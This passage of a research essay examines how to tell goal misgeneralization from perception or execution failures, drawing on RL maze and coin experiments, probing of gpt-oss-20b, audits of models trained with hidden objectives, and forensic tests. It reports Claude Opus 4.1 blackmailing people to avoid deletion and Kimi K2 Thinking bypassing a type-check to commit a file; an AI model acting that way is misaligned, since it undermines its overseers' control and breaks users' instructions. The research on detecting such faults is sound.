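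More varied training would also teach an agent to recognise cheese in unfamiliar places, so the success of that training doesn't show whether the original fault was in the agent's objective or its perception.

### Whether the agent could have pursued the intended goal

Shah and colleagues' definition requires the agent to be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new setting. Their experiment with a misleading partner gives only partial evidence that the agent meets this condition.

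The agent moves through a 3D world full of obstacles and has to visit coloured spheres in an order it doesn't know. It earns a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one, and its inputs include the rewards it has received. During training, a partner that visited the spheres in the right order was sometimes present. The agent learned to follow this partner and to remember the order after the partner left. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it and received repeated penalties.

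The agent could still get past obstacles and follow a partner. By contrast, it got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down, which they count as a loss of capability. But to do well with a bad partner, the agent must also notice the penalties, stop following and find the order by exploring. Shah and colleagues argue that noticing should be easy in principle, because the penalties are in the agent's inputs. Their definition of capability depends on how well an agent does after brief tuning, but they don't report tuning this agent to see whether it could learn to respond to the penalties.

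The Monster Gridworld experiment gives better evidence of capability. The agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn nothing but destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around, and then played 200-step games. After destroying the monsters, it kept collecting shields and picked up fewer apples than an agent that had trained on 200-step games.

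Once the monsters are gone, the intended goal requires only collecting apples. The agent had done this in training and still did it some of the time in the test, so it had the necessary skill. Its objective seems to have been only partly wrong, since it collected too many shields but still collected some apples. A mistaken belief could also explain this behaviour, because shields would still be worth having if the agent hadn't registered that the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step games, which gave it experience without monsters, behaved almost exactly as intended.

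### Inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the networks trained by Langosco and colleagues, which has 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was placed at a random spot in the 5-by-5 region at the top right of each maze.

In the test, the cheese could be anywhere. The researchers looked at 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside the training region and the agent had to choose at some point between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In the rest, it often went towards the corner, though in some it reached neither.

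About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, in which each position corresponds to a part of the maze. The researchers placed the cheese in different spots and found 11 channels that tracked its position. They then used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state during a run to see whether its output changes. They copied the activations of those 11 channels from a run on one maze into a run on another.

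The network's preferred move at the decision point changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly through the information they carry about the cheese's position, although they must carry some other information too.

The researchers could redirect the agent by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set a single position in one channel to a high value, the agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated the average probability, per move, that the agent would follow the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The agent can leave the path at any move, so these figures are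 not the share of squares it reached. It was harder to steer the agent to squares far from the route to the corner. Moving real cheese around the maze redirected the agent better than any of the edits, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers didn't find.

### An object or an objective

These channels encode where the cheese is, although Mini and colleagues describe them as representations of a goal. Editing one is like moving the cheese. An agent whose preferences had not changed would also go somewhere new if it came to believe the cheese was there. To represent the objective, the network would also have to encode something like how much the cheese is worth compared with the corner.

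In another intervention, they recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze and subtracted the difference while the agent was moving. The agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the examples they examined, it behaved as if they had simply hidden the cheese, although this intervention looks more like a change of preference. A difference recorded in one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the difference did not affect how strongly the agent pursued the cheese, which makes sense if the difference mainly signals to the network that cheese is present.

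They had some success in making the agent head for the corner more often by adding the difference between its activations in a maze with a path further into the corner and its activations in the original maze. This may have strengthened a preference for the corner or made the network respond as if a path led there. Subtracting the same difference did not make the agent avoid the corner.

A network with several targets offers a better chance of separating the two. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, which summarises a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, studied an agent trained on Heist, another Procgen game. The agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. In a test maze without locks, where it could have gone straight to the gem, it still went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

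This network mostly used the same channels for every target, with different levels of activation. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, and it could still navigate the maze. The objects had not moved, so this comes closer to changing the objective than editing the position of the cheese did. But activations normally rise as the agent collects each object, and the thesis suggests that the edit imitates a later stage of the game, when the agent already has the blue key. If so, the edit changed the agent's representation of the game's stage and left its order of targets the same. The edit also pushed the network into states that don't occur in normal play, so it may not have worked through the usual mechanism.

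### One goal or several

Mini and colleagues conclude that the maze network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances:

- from the cheese to the top right corner, in a straight line
- from the point of decision to the cheese, in steps
- from the point of decision to the cheese, in a straight line.

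The agent was more likely to go for the cheese when each distance was short. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time.

The researchers give particular weight to the straight-line distance to the cheese. These mazes have only one path between any two squares, so the behavior of an agent that planned efficiently would depend on the number of steps to the cheese, not on how close it looked. The researchers infer that seeing cheese nearby activates the goal of reaching it. The evidence for this is weak, because leaving out the straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7%, and that distance is closely correlated with the number of steps. Leaving out the distance between the cheese and the corner lowered the accuracy much further, to 75.9%.

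An agent could produce much the same pattern by following a single rule, which is to head for the top right until it is close to the cheese and then go to the cheese. This rule would have worked well in training, because the cheese could be on any free square in the corner region and reaching the region earned nothing by itself. In the test, the agent would appear to alternate between two goals. The results rule out an agent whose only goal is the corner, and also one whose only goal is the cheese and that can plan a path to it. They don't show whether the network contains two separate goals or one rule with two stages.

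### Could the agent have failed to see the coin?

Langosco and colleagues write in their introduction that an agent that has only seen coins beside the end wall "might not recognize the coin" in the middle of a level. If the agent's objective is to reach the coin but it overlooks the coin and goes to where coins usually are, its objective is correct and its perception is at fault.

The agent's skill at running and jumping doesn't show whether it saw the coin and had no interest in it or never saw it, because it would need that skill in either case. Its indifference to the coin is also consistent with both explanations. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment with an invisible coin, the agent earned almost the same reward, apparently by bumping into the coin on its way to the end. In the original experiment, the agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have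 missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had a small influence on them.

The test with the altered wall is modest evidence that the agent had the wrong goal. We might expect an agent that believed the coin was beside the wall to stop there, though one still searching for the coin could also have gone on. The critic's estimates are evidence against the idea that the coin's unfamiliar position was the problem, because the coin did not affect them even at the end of the level, where it had always been in training.

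The network may never have learned to recognise coins, since it could earn full reward without doing so. In that case it is misleading to say that it wanted the coin and overlooked it, because a network that can't pick out coins is unlikely to have them as its objective. Researchers can check this by reading the policy if it is simple enough. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses decision trees, which choose each move through a series of explicit tests on the agent's inputs. In its example, a grid game, the goal was always in the top right corner during training. If none of the tree's tests depends on where the goal is, the agent can't be looking for it.

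Of the original four games, keys and chests provides the strongest evidence of a wrong goal. The agent had to find and use both kinds of object in training, and it continued to do so in the test, where only their numbers had changed. The game shows the keys the agent has already collected in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of the game trying to collect those too, which looks like a perceptual mistake. Even then, it was pursuing keys it didn't need.

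Channels inside the maze network tracked the cheese even in places where it had never been in training, so at least part of the network could still detect it there. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined a layer nearer the output, where many channels indicate which way to go. When the cheese was outside the training region, these channels often pointed to the top right instead. In such cases, the fault seems to arise between detecting the cheese and choosing a direction, which would make it a fault in the objective or in execution. To confirm this, researchers could compare how accurately the cheese-tracking channels work in mazes where the agent takes the cheese and in mazes where it doesn't. Equal accuracy would largely rule out a perception failure. The finding may not apply to every network, since those trained with the cheese only in the corner square,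 or only in the 2-by-2 region at the corner, did not pursue it outside the 5-by-5 region.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the agent's image of the maze with the yellow line had made lines invisible about 50% of the time, but gems only about 20%. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem may therefore have come from not seeing the line. They built a simpler version in which both objects were visible, and most agents still preferred a yellow gem to a red line.

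When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, however, many agents chose the line. The agents receive red, green and blue as separate grids of numbers, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent could therefore learn to find a yellow line by looking only for green, and would then go to a green line too. Agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and its training levels, relied on different colours. How these agents detected the target largely determined which objects they pursued, so they had no separate objective against which to judge their perception.

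Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied such preferences on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, then trained most of them again with another target. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object a score for that agent. To predict the agent's choices, they used the noisy-rationality formula with these scores as the objects' values and β set to 1. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that it will choose A over C 88% of the time. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even between objects that had never appeared together in training. Shape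 generally mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second target didn't have.

An agent with consistent preferences is probably not confused at random, but it may be making the same perceptual mistake every time. For example, an agent trained to reach a red cross may go to a red plus because it values red objects, or because it mistakes the plus for a cross. Some of the test mazes contain both shapes. If an agent nearly always chooses the cross in those mazes, it can tell the two apart, so it must have some other reason for going to the plus when there is no cross.

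## Evidence from inside language models

Probes can help show what a model had registered when it acted, because they read activations from the run in which it made its choice. Asking the model about the facts in a separate run can't show this. Okcu and colleagues used probes to calculate the belief-action gap for gpt-oss-20b's moves.

### Dividing the loss from a bad move

The calculation starts with expected regret, the value an agent gives up on average by making its move instead of the best one. Let b(s) be the probability that the probes give to state s, and let V(s, a) be the value of the state that action a leads to from s. If the agent takes action a, its expected regret is

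Δ = Σ b(s) [max V(s, a′) − V(s, a)]

The best action a′ can differ from one state to the next, so part of Δ comes from not knowing the state. To separate that part, let M be the highest average value that any single action can achieve:

M = max Σ b(s) V(s, a′)

Adding and subtracting M splits the regret in two:

R = M − Σ b(s) V(s, a)

I = Σ b(s) max V(s, a′) − M

Δ = R + I

R is the belief-action gap and I is the value of perfect information. Neither can be negative, because no single action has a higher average value than M, and an agent that knows its state can do at least as well as one that must choose a single action for every state it might be in.

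Suppose an agent is in one of two neighbouring cells. Cell X is directly below the key and has a wall on its right. Cell Y is to the left of X and has a wall above it. The agent values Y at 1, X at 2 and the key's cell at 3. Moving up is worth 3 from X but only 1 from Y, where the wall stops it. The agent moves right, which is worth 2 from either cell because it ends up on X both times.

| Belief that it is on X | Value of moving up | Value of moving right | Value with perfect information | R | I | Δ |
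|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The agent makes the same move and has the same preferences in both rows. R is lower in the bottom row only because the agent is less sure where it is, which makes moving right more reasonable.

### How reasoning changed the gap

Okcu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b play 200 games on one 9-by-9 grid with a key and a door, for a total of 3,194 decisions. They measured each decision before and after the model reasoned. For the first measurement, they made the model name a move without reasoning and read its activations at the end of the prompt. For the second, they used the move it made after reasoning and its activations at the end of that reasoning.

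| Decisions | Average R | Average I | Average Δ | Average belief entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, before reasoning | 0.467 | 0.214 | 0.681 | 1.494 |
| All, after reasoning | 0.268 | 0.314 | 0.582 | 2.085 |
| Probes correct, before | 0.514 | 0.163 | 0.676 | 1.106 |
| Probes correct, after | 0.288 | 0.266 | 0.554 | 1.811 |
| New states, before | 0.316 | 0.384 | 0.700 | 2.788 |
| New states, after | 0.199 | 0.472 | 0.670 | 3.020 |

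Entropy measures how widely the decoded belief is spread over the possible states. The "probes correct" rows cover the 2,465 decisions in which every probe's best guess was right both times. The "new states" rows cover 762 decisions in states the researchers kept out of the probes' training.

R fell in all three groups, while entropy rose. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the model's moves more consistent with its beliefs about the grid but did not make those beliefs sharper.

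Some of the fall in R may have another explanation, since the two-cell example suggests that a more spread-out belief can lower R even when the move stays the same. Looking only at decisions where the probes were correct doesn't remove this effect, because entropy rose there too. The extra uncertainty may also come from the probes rather than the model. In new states, their best guess of the agent's location was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The grid was still in the prompt, so the model could consult it even if the last few tokens no longer encoded it clearly. Scoring the final moves against the beliefs decoded before reasoning, with the same set of values for both measurements, would show how much of the fall came from better moves. The researchers fitted the "before" and "after" values separately.

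### How a wrong goal disappears into the values

The method has a more serious limit for detecting a goal mismatch, because it can't show whether an agent's preference is the intended one. Okcu and colleagues chose the values that best predicted the model's own moves, using the noisy-rationality formula with β set to 1. If an agent always headed for the door, the fitted values would be highest at the door, and each step towards it would have a small R, even if the door wasn't the intended goal. The gap can therefore show only that an agent's moves don't fit any steady preference the method can find.

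The fitted values also described the model poorly. In states left out of the fitting, they predicted 45.2% of the moves it made after reasoning and 29.2% of the moves it was forced to make before reasoning. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time. A large R may therefore mean either that the model acted against its preferences or that the researchers estimated those preferences badly.

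To find out why the fit was weak, the researchers ran a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms. They fitted the same kind of values to the model's moves and to those of a planner, a program that finds the shortest route, keeping everything else the same. Accuracy was 45.4% for the model's moves and 96.0% for the planner's. The activations therefore contain enough information to rank the moves correctly, and the fitting method can extract it. The fit is weak because the model's moves are less regular than the planner's.

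This is some evidence against the agent having a single wrong goal. An agent that competently pursued the door would be about as predictable as the planner, so the method should have fitted its moves well. An agent that switched between several goals would be harder to predict. The planner result doesn't show that the network itself ranks the moves correctly, because the researchers supplied the right answers and the fitting procedure found a way to calculate them from the activations.

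Okcu and colleagues used the planner only to check the fit, but its values could be more useful as a second way to measure the gap. An agent with a wrong goal should have a small gap when researchers use values fitted to its own moves and a large one when they use the planner's. An execution failure should produce a large gap with both, as long as the errors are irregular enough not to be mistaken for a preference.

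### Worse choices without worse beliefs

The researchers also tracked how 1,276 decisions formed by stopping the reasoning at many points and making the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 of these decisions, the model also stated its choice in the text. The forced choice had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens, so the model may make a decision well before stating it.

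For 46 decisions, the researchers asked six factual questions at each point: whether there was a wall on each side of the agent, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. The model's preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed only 14 of those times. The model switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six answers were correct throughout.

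These 66 cases are good candidates for execution failures, but the six questions would fail the sufficiency check that Li and colleagues propose, because two places in the grid can have the same walls around them but need different moves. The model may have answered all six questions correctly and still been wrong about the way to the key.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues tested what controls the choice by joining the prompt from one decision to part of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move. When they forced a choice, the model gave the move from the borrowed reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move that belonged with the prompt.

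Inserting one sentence into the model's reasoning often changed its move. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a claim that the model's second-choice move was correct. If the model had, up to that point, given the move it would otherwise have chosen a probability below 0.7, it switched to the suggested move every time. When that probability was at least 0.95, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. The inserted claim may have given the model a false belief, so the experiment shows that the reasoning text influences the decision, but not why the model's own decisions go wrong.

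Editing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning so far. When they tried steering, which here meant adding a direction associated with a particular move to the activations, the model switched to that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction of the same size. Copying a small part of the activations from another run never produced the intended move. Replacing the activations of the whole window produced it in 20.8% of pairs at the most effective layer.

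A small network could predict from the same window how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 when predicting from the length of the reasoning. But predicting how firmly the model had decided doesn't imply that the researchers had found where it represented its chosen move. They also had no direction already known to control this model's moves, which they could have used to check that their steering method could work. The model could also reread the earlier reasoning after the edit.

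### Decoding the agent's map

An agent may also misperceive a grid but move sensibly given what it perceives. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They used the same model, gpt-oss-20b, on grids from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15, mostly without keys or doors. Their probes decoded a rough map of the whole grid from the model's activations. The map usually showed the agent and the goal near their true positions but missed many walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the decoded map.

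On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were best on the decoded map. Among the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9% were best on the decoded map. The researchers infer that a substantial share of failures came from a false or imprecise picture of the grid, while the model was still pursuing the goal.

That share is probably too high, because the decoded map predicted the model's behaviour less well than the real grid did. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of the model's moves were best in the real grid and 90.1% were best on the decoded map. Most moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the real grid (87% for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest), so the model must often have had better information than the probes recovered. Some of the apparently explained errors may also be coincidences, since a map that puts the agent one cell out of place will make some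 bad moves look good. Arghal and colleagues found that the map explained more moves when they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also gives any move more chances to count as right.

Rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly change performance, so a habit of moving in one direction is unlikely to explain many of the errors in these games.

The model's behavior in another version of the task looks more like a goal mismatch. The grid contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The model picked it up in 17% of games, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. When two routes to the goal were equally short, it took the one with the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the instructions. Alternatively, the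 model may have misread the prompt, which still explained how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. Removing those lines would help separate the two explanations.

The researchers also tried activation patching, using pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. Patching one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers together did change it, if they patched either the tokens that describe the grid or the token just before the answer. But replacing every layer's activations for the grid is much like showing the model a different grid, so this result doesn't identify which part of the network turns the map into a move.

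### Why readable information may go unused

A simple calculation shows how a network can contain information that doesn't affect its choice. Let h be the list of activations at one point in the network. Suppose a probe reads a fact by calculating w · h, and the network's next step depends only on u · h. Here w and u are directions in the space of activations. Adding an amount c of the direction w to the activations changes the next step's input by

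c (u · w)

If the two directions are perpendicular, u · w is zero and the edit changes the probe's reading but not the choice of move. Telling the agent in the prompt that it has no key will leave traces in the activations, and a probe trained on enough labelled examples can find those traces whether or not the choice of move depends on them.

A failed edit doesn't prove the information is unused, because a network may hold the same information in several places. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, found such redundancy in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a model that writes code. Their prompts listed two to four sub-tasks for the model to program in order. They found 122 attention heads, components that bring information from earlier parts of the text to the current position, whose outputs carried the next sub-task before the model began writing it. The model could still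 usually do the sub-task after they blocked these heads' access to the prompt and the code, but its performance fell sharply when they did the same to a broader set of 250 heads.

Just before the model began a sub-task, Sen Sharma and colleagues also replaced the information that the 250 heads read from the task description with information from a prompt that called for a different sub-task. The model carried out the substituted sub-task about 94% of the time, even when the other prompt had asked for a different programming language. Precise edits to a model's activations can therefore change what it does next.

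The researchers propose that the model repeatedly works out its current goal from the instructions and what it has already written, rather than carrying the goal forward from token to token. If gpt-oss-20b does the same, that would help explain why edits to 12 tokens of its reasoning had so little effect, since it could recover the goal from the rest of the text.

The successful edits changed which instruction the model followed, but they don't show which objective it would pursue if its instructions conflicted with something it had learned in training. Similarly, moving the maze network's internal record of the cheese redirected the network but didn't show how much it valued cheese.

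### Knowing when to use a tool

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied whether models use a tool, such as a calculator or search engine, when they need one. They defined need separately for each model by giving it every question ten times without tools. If the model got all ten answers right, they counted a tool as unnecessary for that question. Otherwise, they counted it as necessary. They then offered the tool and recorded whether the model used it.

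The table shows the results for 4,000 arithmetic problems, as percentages of all the problems.

| Model | Needed a tool but didn't call it | Called a tool it didn't need | Total mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 26.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 38.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 54.0 |

On 817 factual questions from the benchmark TruthfulQA, the total mismatch was between 30.8% and 41.8%.

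The definition of need is strict. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting ten right answers in a row, so it would often be counted as needing a tool for a question it can nearly always answer. Calling a tool without needing it may not be an error. If a model's goal is a correct answer and it has no reason to avoid tool calls, checking easy sums with a calculator is sensible. Most of Qwen3-8B's mismatch on arithmetic consists of such unneeded calls and may reflect a preference for caution. Failing to call a needed tool is a clearer sign of an error.

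Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict from the activations whether the model needed a tool, and another to predict whether it would call one. Both probes were often accurate, though the need probe was less accurate on TruthfulQA. They then used the need probe, at the last token and layer before the answer, to classify each question. In the two models they traced in detail, the probe was correct in most of the cases where the model's tool use didn't match its need. These mismatches often occurred even when the probe's confidence was high. The researchers conclude that the models mostly recognise when they need a tool but fail to act on it.

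They also compared the two probes' directions. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. In some middle layers, the "tool needed" and "tool called" directions partly agreed, but they were nearly perpendicular in the late layers at the last token, where the model produces its next output. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the cosine at that point was −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

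The right angle between the probes' directions is weaker evidence than it appears. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular. The researchers also trained the probes on different labels, since the models often called tools they didn't need and failed to call tools they needed. Classifiers trained to predict different things will usually have different directions, so the angle may largely reflect the mismatch already shown in the table. The need for a tool could also have influenced the decision in an earlier layer, with only the decision left for a probe to detect at the end.

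Steering gives more direct evidence, but only about the tool call itself. Adding or subtracting the "tool called" direction corrected 66% to 100% of mismatched cases, depending on the model, the dataset and the type of mistake. Cheng and colleagues did not steer along the "tool needed" direction, because no output shows whether the model represents a tool as needed. But they could have checked whether such steering changed how often the model called tools, which would have tested whether this signal affects its decisions.

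It is also unclear how much the models know. Long sums are harder than short ones, so a probe could learn to predict failure from the length of a sum even if the model had made no judgement about its own ability. When the researchers asked the models whether they needed a tool, the answers matched the measured need poorly. Llama-3.1-8B answered that it didn't need one for any TruthfulQA question. Using the probe to force or block tool calls still reduced Qwen3-8B's mismatch on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%. But this remedy bypasses the model's own decision, so it would work whether the original fault was a failure to act on what the model knew or a preference for using tools.

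### Knowledge lost at the last step

Information that looks hidden may already have reached the model's output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model said yes to all of them. Yet when a probe was given one valid and one invalid conclusion, it scored the valid one higher 96% of the time.

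Before it answers, the model gives a score to "yes" and a score to "no". In 89% of such pairs, "yes" outscored "no" by more for the valid conclusion, so the scores already contained most of the information the probe had found. The model always answered yes because "yes" always had the higher score. Moving the cut-off for the difference between the scores, without any other change to the model, raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%.

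Villuri and colleagues use this comparison to separate three explanations for answers that are no better than chance.

| Probe separates right from wrong | Output scores separate right from wrong | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The cut-off is in the wrong place |
| Yes | No | The model computes the answer, but it doesn't reach the output |
| No | No | The probes find no answer in the network |

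The same check would help with tool use. If a model's probability of calling a tool is higher for questions that need one, but never high enough to trigger a call, the cut-off is badly placed. The model would need only a small correction, and there would be little reason to suspect that it has a different objective.

Counting the cases where a probe is right and the model is wrong can exaggerate hidden knowledge. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports such cases in 32.0% of samples from planning tasks where the model had to judge whether an answer was valid. On average, the probe was right 66% of the time and the model 50%. If the two were unrelated, the probe would be right and the model wrong in 0.66 × 0.50, or 33%, of samples. The reported share is close to that, so it can't show that the model failed to express a correct judgement in those cases.

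### A model trained to have a hidden objective

To learn what a goal mismatch looks like inside a model, researchers need a model whose wrong goal they already know. Anthropic built one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The model's hidden objective was reward-model sycophancy, which means giving answers that the system scoring them during training (the reward model) would rate highly, even if users wanted something else. Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model, and three identified the objective.

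The internal evidence came from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often match to a topic. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. The teams also had other techniques, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation, where it might reveal what it had learned to hide as an assistant.

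Features about pleasing a reward model are irrelevant to answering an ordinary question, so finding them there suggests a specific alternative objective. In an execution failure, investigators should instead find the right facts and the intended objective, but no competing objective that explains the action.

An active feature shows only that the model is processing a topic. A model that had read about reward models in training might activate the same features without trying to please a reward model. To test whether the features are part of an objective, investigators could suppress them and check whether the unwanted behaviour stops while the model's other abilities remain. They could also check whether the features predict the model's behaviour in new situations where pleasing the reward model and helping the user require different answers.

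Sen Sharma and colleagues studied another badly behaved model, which other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice and which then gave bad advice on other subjects too. They used their attention heads to produce a description of what the model was about to do. When a user complained about her husband, the description was of drastic advice, while the description for the same model before that training was of milder advice. These are selected examples, and the descriptions didn't always match the answers the models went on to give. The descriptions are also of the next answer, and a harmful answer could come from either a wrong objective or a false belief about what would help.

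Failing to find a hidden objective is weak evidence that a model doesn't have one. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They matched the models so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily internal tools could detect a quirk, and sparse autoencoders provided little useful information. Quirks were often harder to detect when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary training instead of adding them afterwards, and generally much harder when the model learned them by imitating another model's answers.

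In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found similar limits in 56 models, each of which they had trained to have a planted behaviour and not to admit to it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model. Its best tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed activations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the models.

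None of these studies compared a known goal mismatch with a known execution failure in the same task. Researchers could do this in the key-and-door grid by training one copy of a model to head for doors and another to reach the goal. They would then add noise to the late layers of the second copy until it made about as many mistakes as the first. If the belief-action gap, the probes and the features could not distinguish the two copies, they would be of little use for diagnosing an agent whose fault is unknown.

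## Experiments that change instructions, incentives or effort

When a network's activations don't show why a language-model agent acted badly, investigators can return the agent to the point where it did so and change one feature of the prompt or the environment. They can then run it hundreds of times to see whether it acts differently. If the agent misread its instructions, it should behave well once they are clear, whereas an agent with a different objective should respond more to changes in what it stands to gain or lose.

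*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work model forensics. Investigators use it to find out whether a model knowingly acted against the user's intent or made a mistake. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on the same method, describes two steps:

1. Read the model's chain of thought and collect hypotheses about why it acted.
2. Change the environment so that the hypotheses predict different behaviour, and see which prediction holds.

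The researchers use the reasoning text only to form hypotheses, because it may not reflect what produced the action. Nobody has an independent record of a model's reasons, so the researchers check whether several experiments with different weaknesses agree.

The starting situation should also give the model a legitimate way to do the task and a clear idea of what the user wants, and the prompt shouldn't push it towards the bad action. In one experiment that the essay describes, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people in 86% of runs when it faced deletion. The prompt had told it to consider what its situation meant for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Without that instruction, the rate fell to 18%.

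### A model that skipped the type errors

The essay's main example is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its task was to add an automatic check to a software library, add a small marker file, and commit the file (save it to the project's history). The check looks for type errors, places where the code uses the wrong kind of data. The library already had a great many, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi could either fix them all or break its instructions and commit the file some other way.

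The agent used a workaround in 13% of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work, and sometimes arguments that its own approach was more proper than the user's. The researchers tested three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi prefers less effort | With fewer errors to fix, it uses fewer workarounds | The rate fell smoothly |
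| Kimi wrongly thinks it should leave the errors alone | Asked about the task in the third person, it sometimes advises leaving them | It never did |
| Kimi knows the user would object | After a workaround, it more often chooses a review too narrow to reveal it | It didn't |

Kimi always gave the right advice but acted against it in about one run in eight, which is a knowing-doing gap. It was able to do the work, since it fixed every error in other runs. If the cause was a preference for less effort, the gap would be a mild goal mismatch.

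The first result is weaker evidence for that preference than it looks, because an execution failure could produce the same pattern. More errors mean more steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. If Kimi had a 0.5% chance of abandoning the job at each fix, it would abandon a job with 28 errors 13% of the time and a job with 14 errors 7% of the time. The timing of the workarounds would help tell the two explanations apart. A model that avoids effort should often choose the workaround as soon as it sees how many errors there are, while a model that slips at random should switch to it at any point in the work. Kimi's remarks about the amount of work fit effort avoidance better.

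### Looking for a cover-up

Even if Kimi was avoiding effort, it may not have known that the user would object. The researchers reasoned that a model that knew would try to hide its workaround, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would check. Kimi chose a narrow review no more often after a workaround than after an honest run.

The essay treats this failed prediction as weak evidence that Kimi didn't know the user would object. Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to take a shortcut but not to conceal one. Suppose that such experiments find a noticeable increase in narrow reviews 40% of the time when the model knows the user would object, and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Finding the increase would multiply the odds that the model knew by eight. Not finding it would multiply them by 60/95, or about 0.63, a much smaller change.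 The essay therefore advises investigators to conclude little from a failed prediction unless they have reason to think the test would have worked.

Kimi's advice in the third person suggests the opposite, since a model that always recommends fixing the errors seems to know what the user wants. But it gave that advice in a separate run, and during the task it may have persuaded itself that its approach was acceptable. The researchers conclude that the laziness is real and that they have no substantial evidence of misalignment, but say they could easily be wrong.

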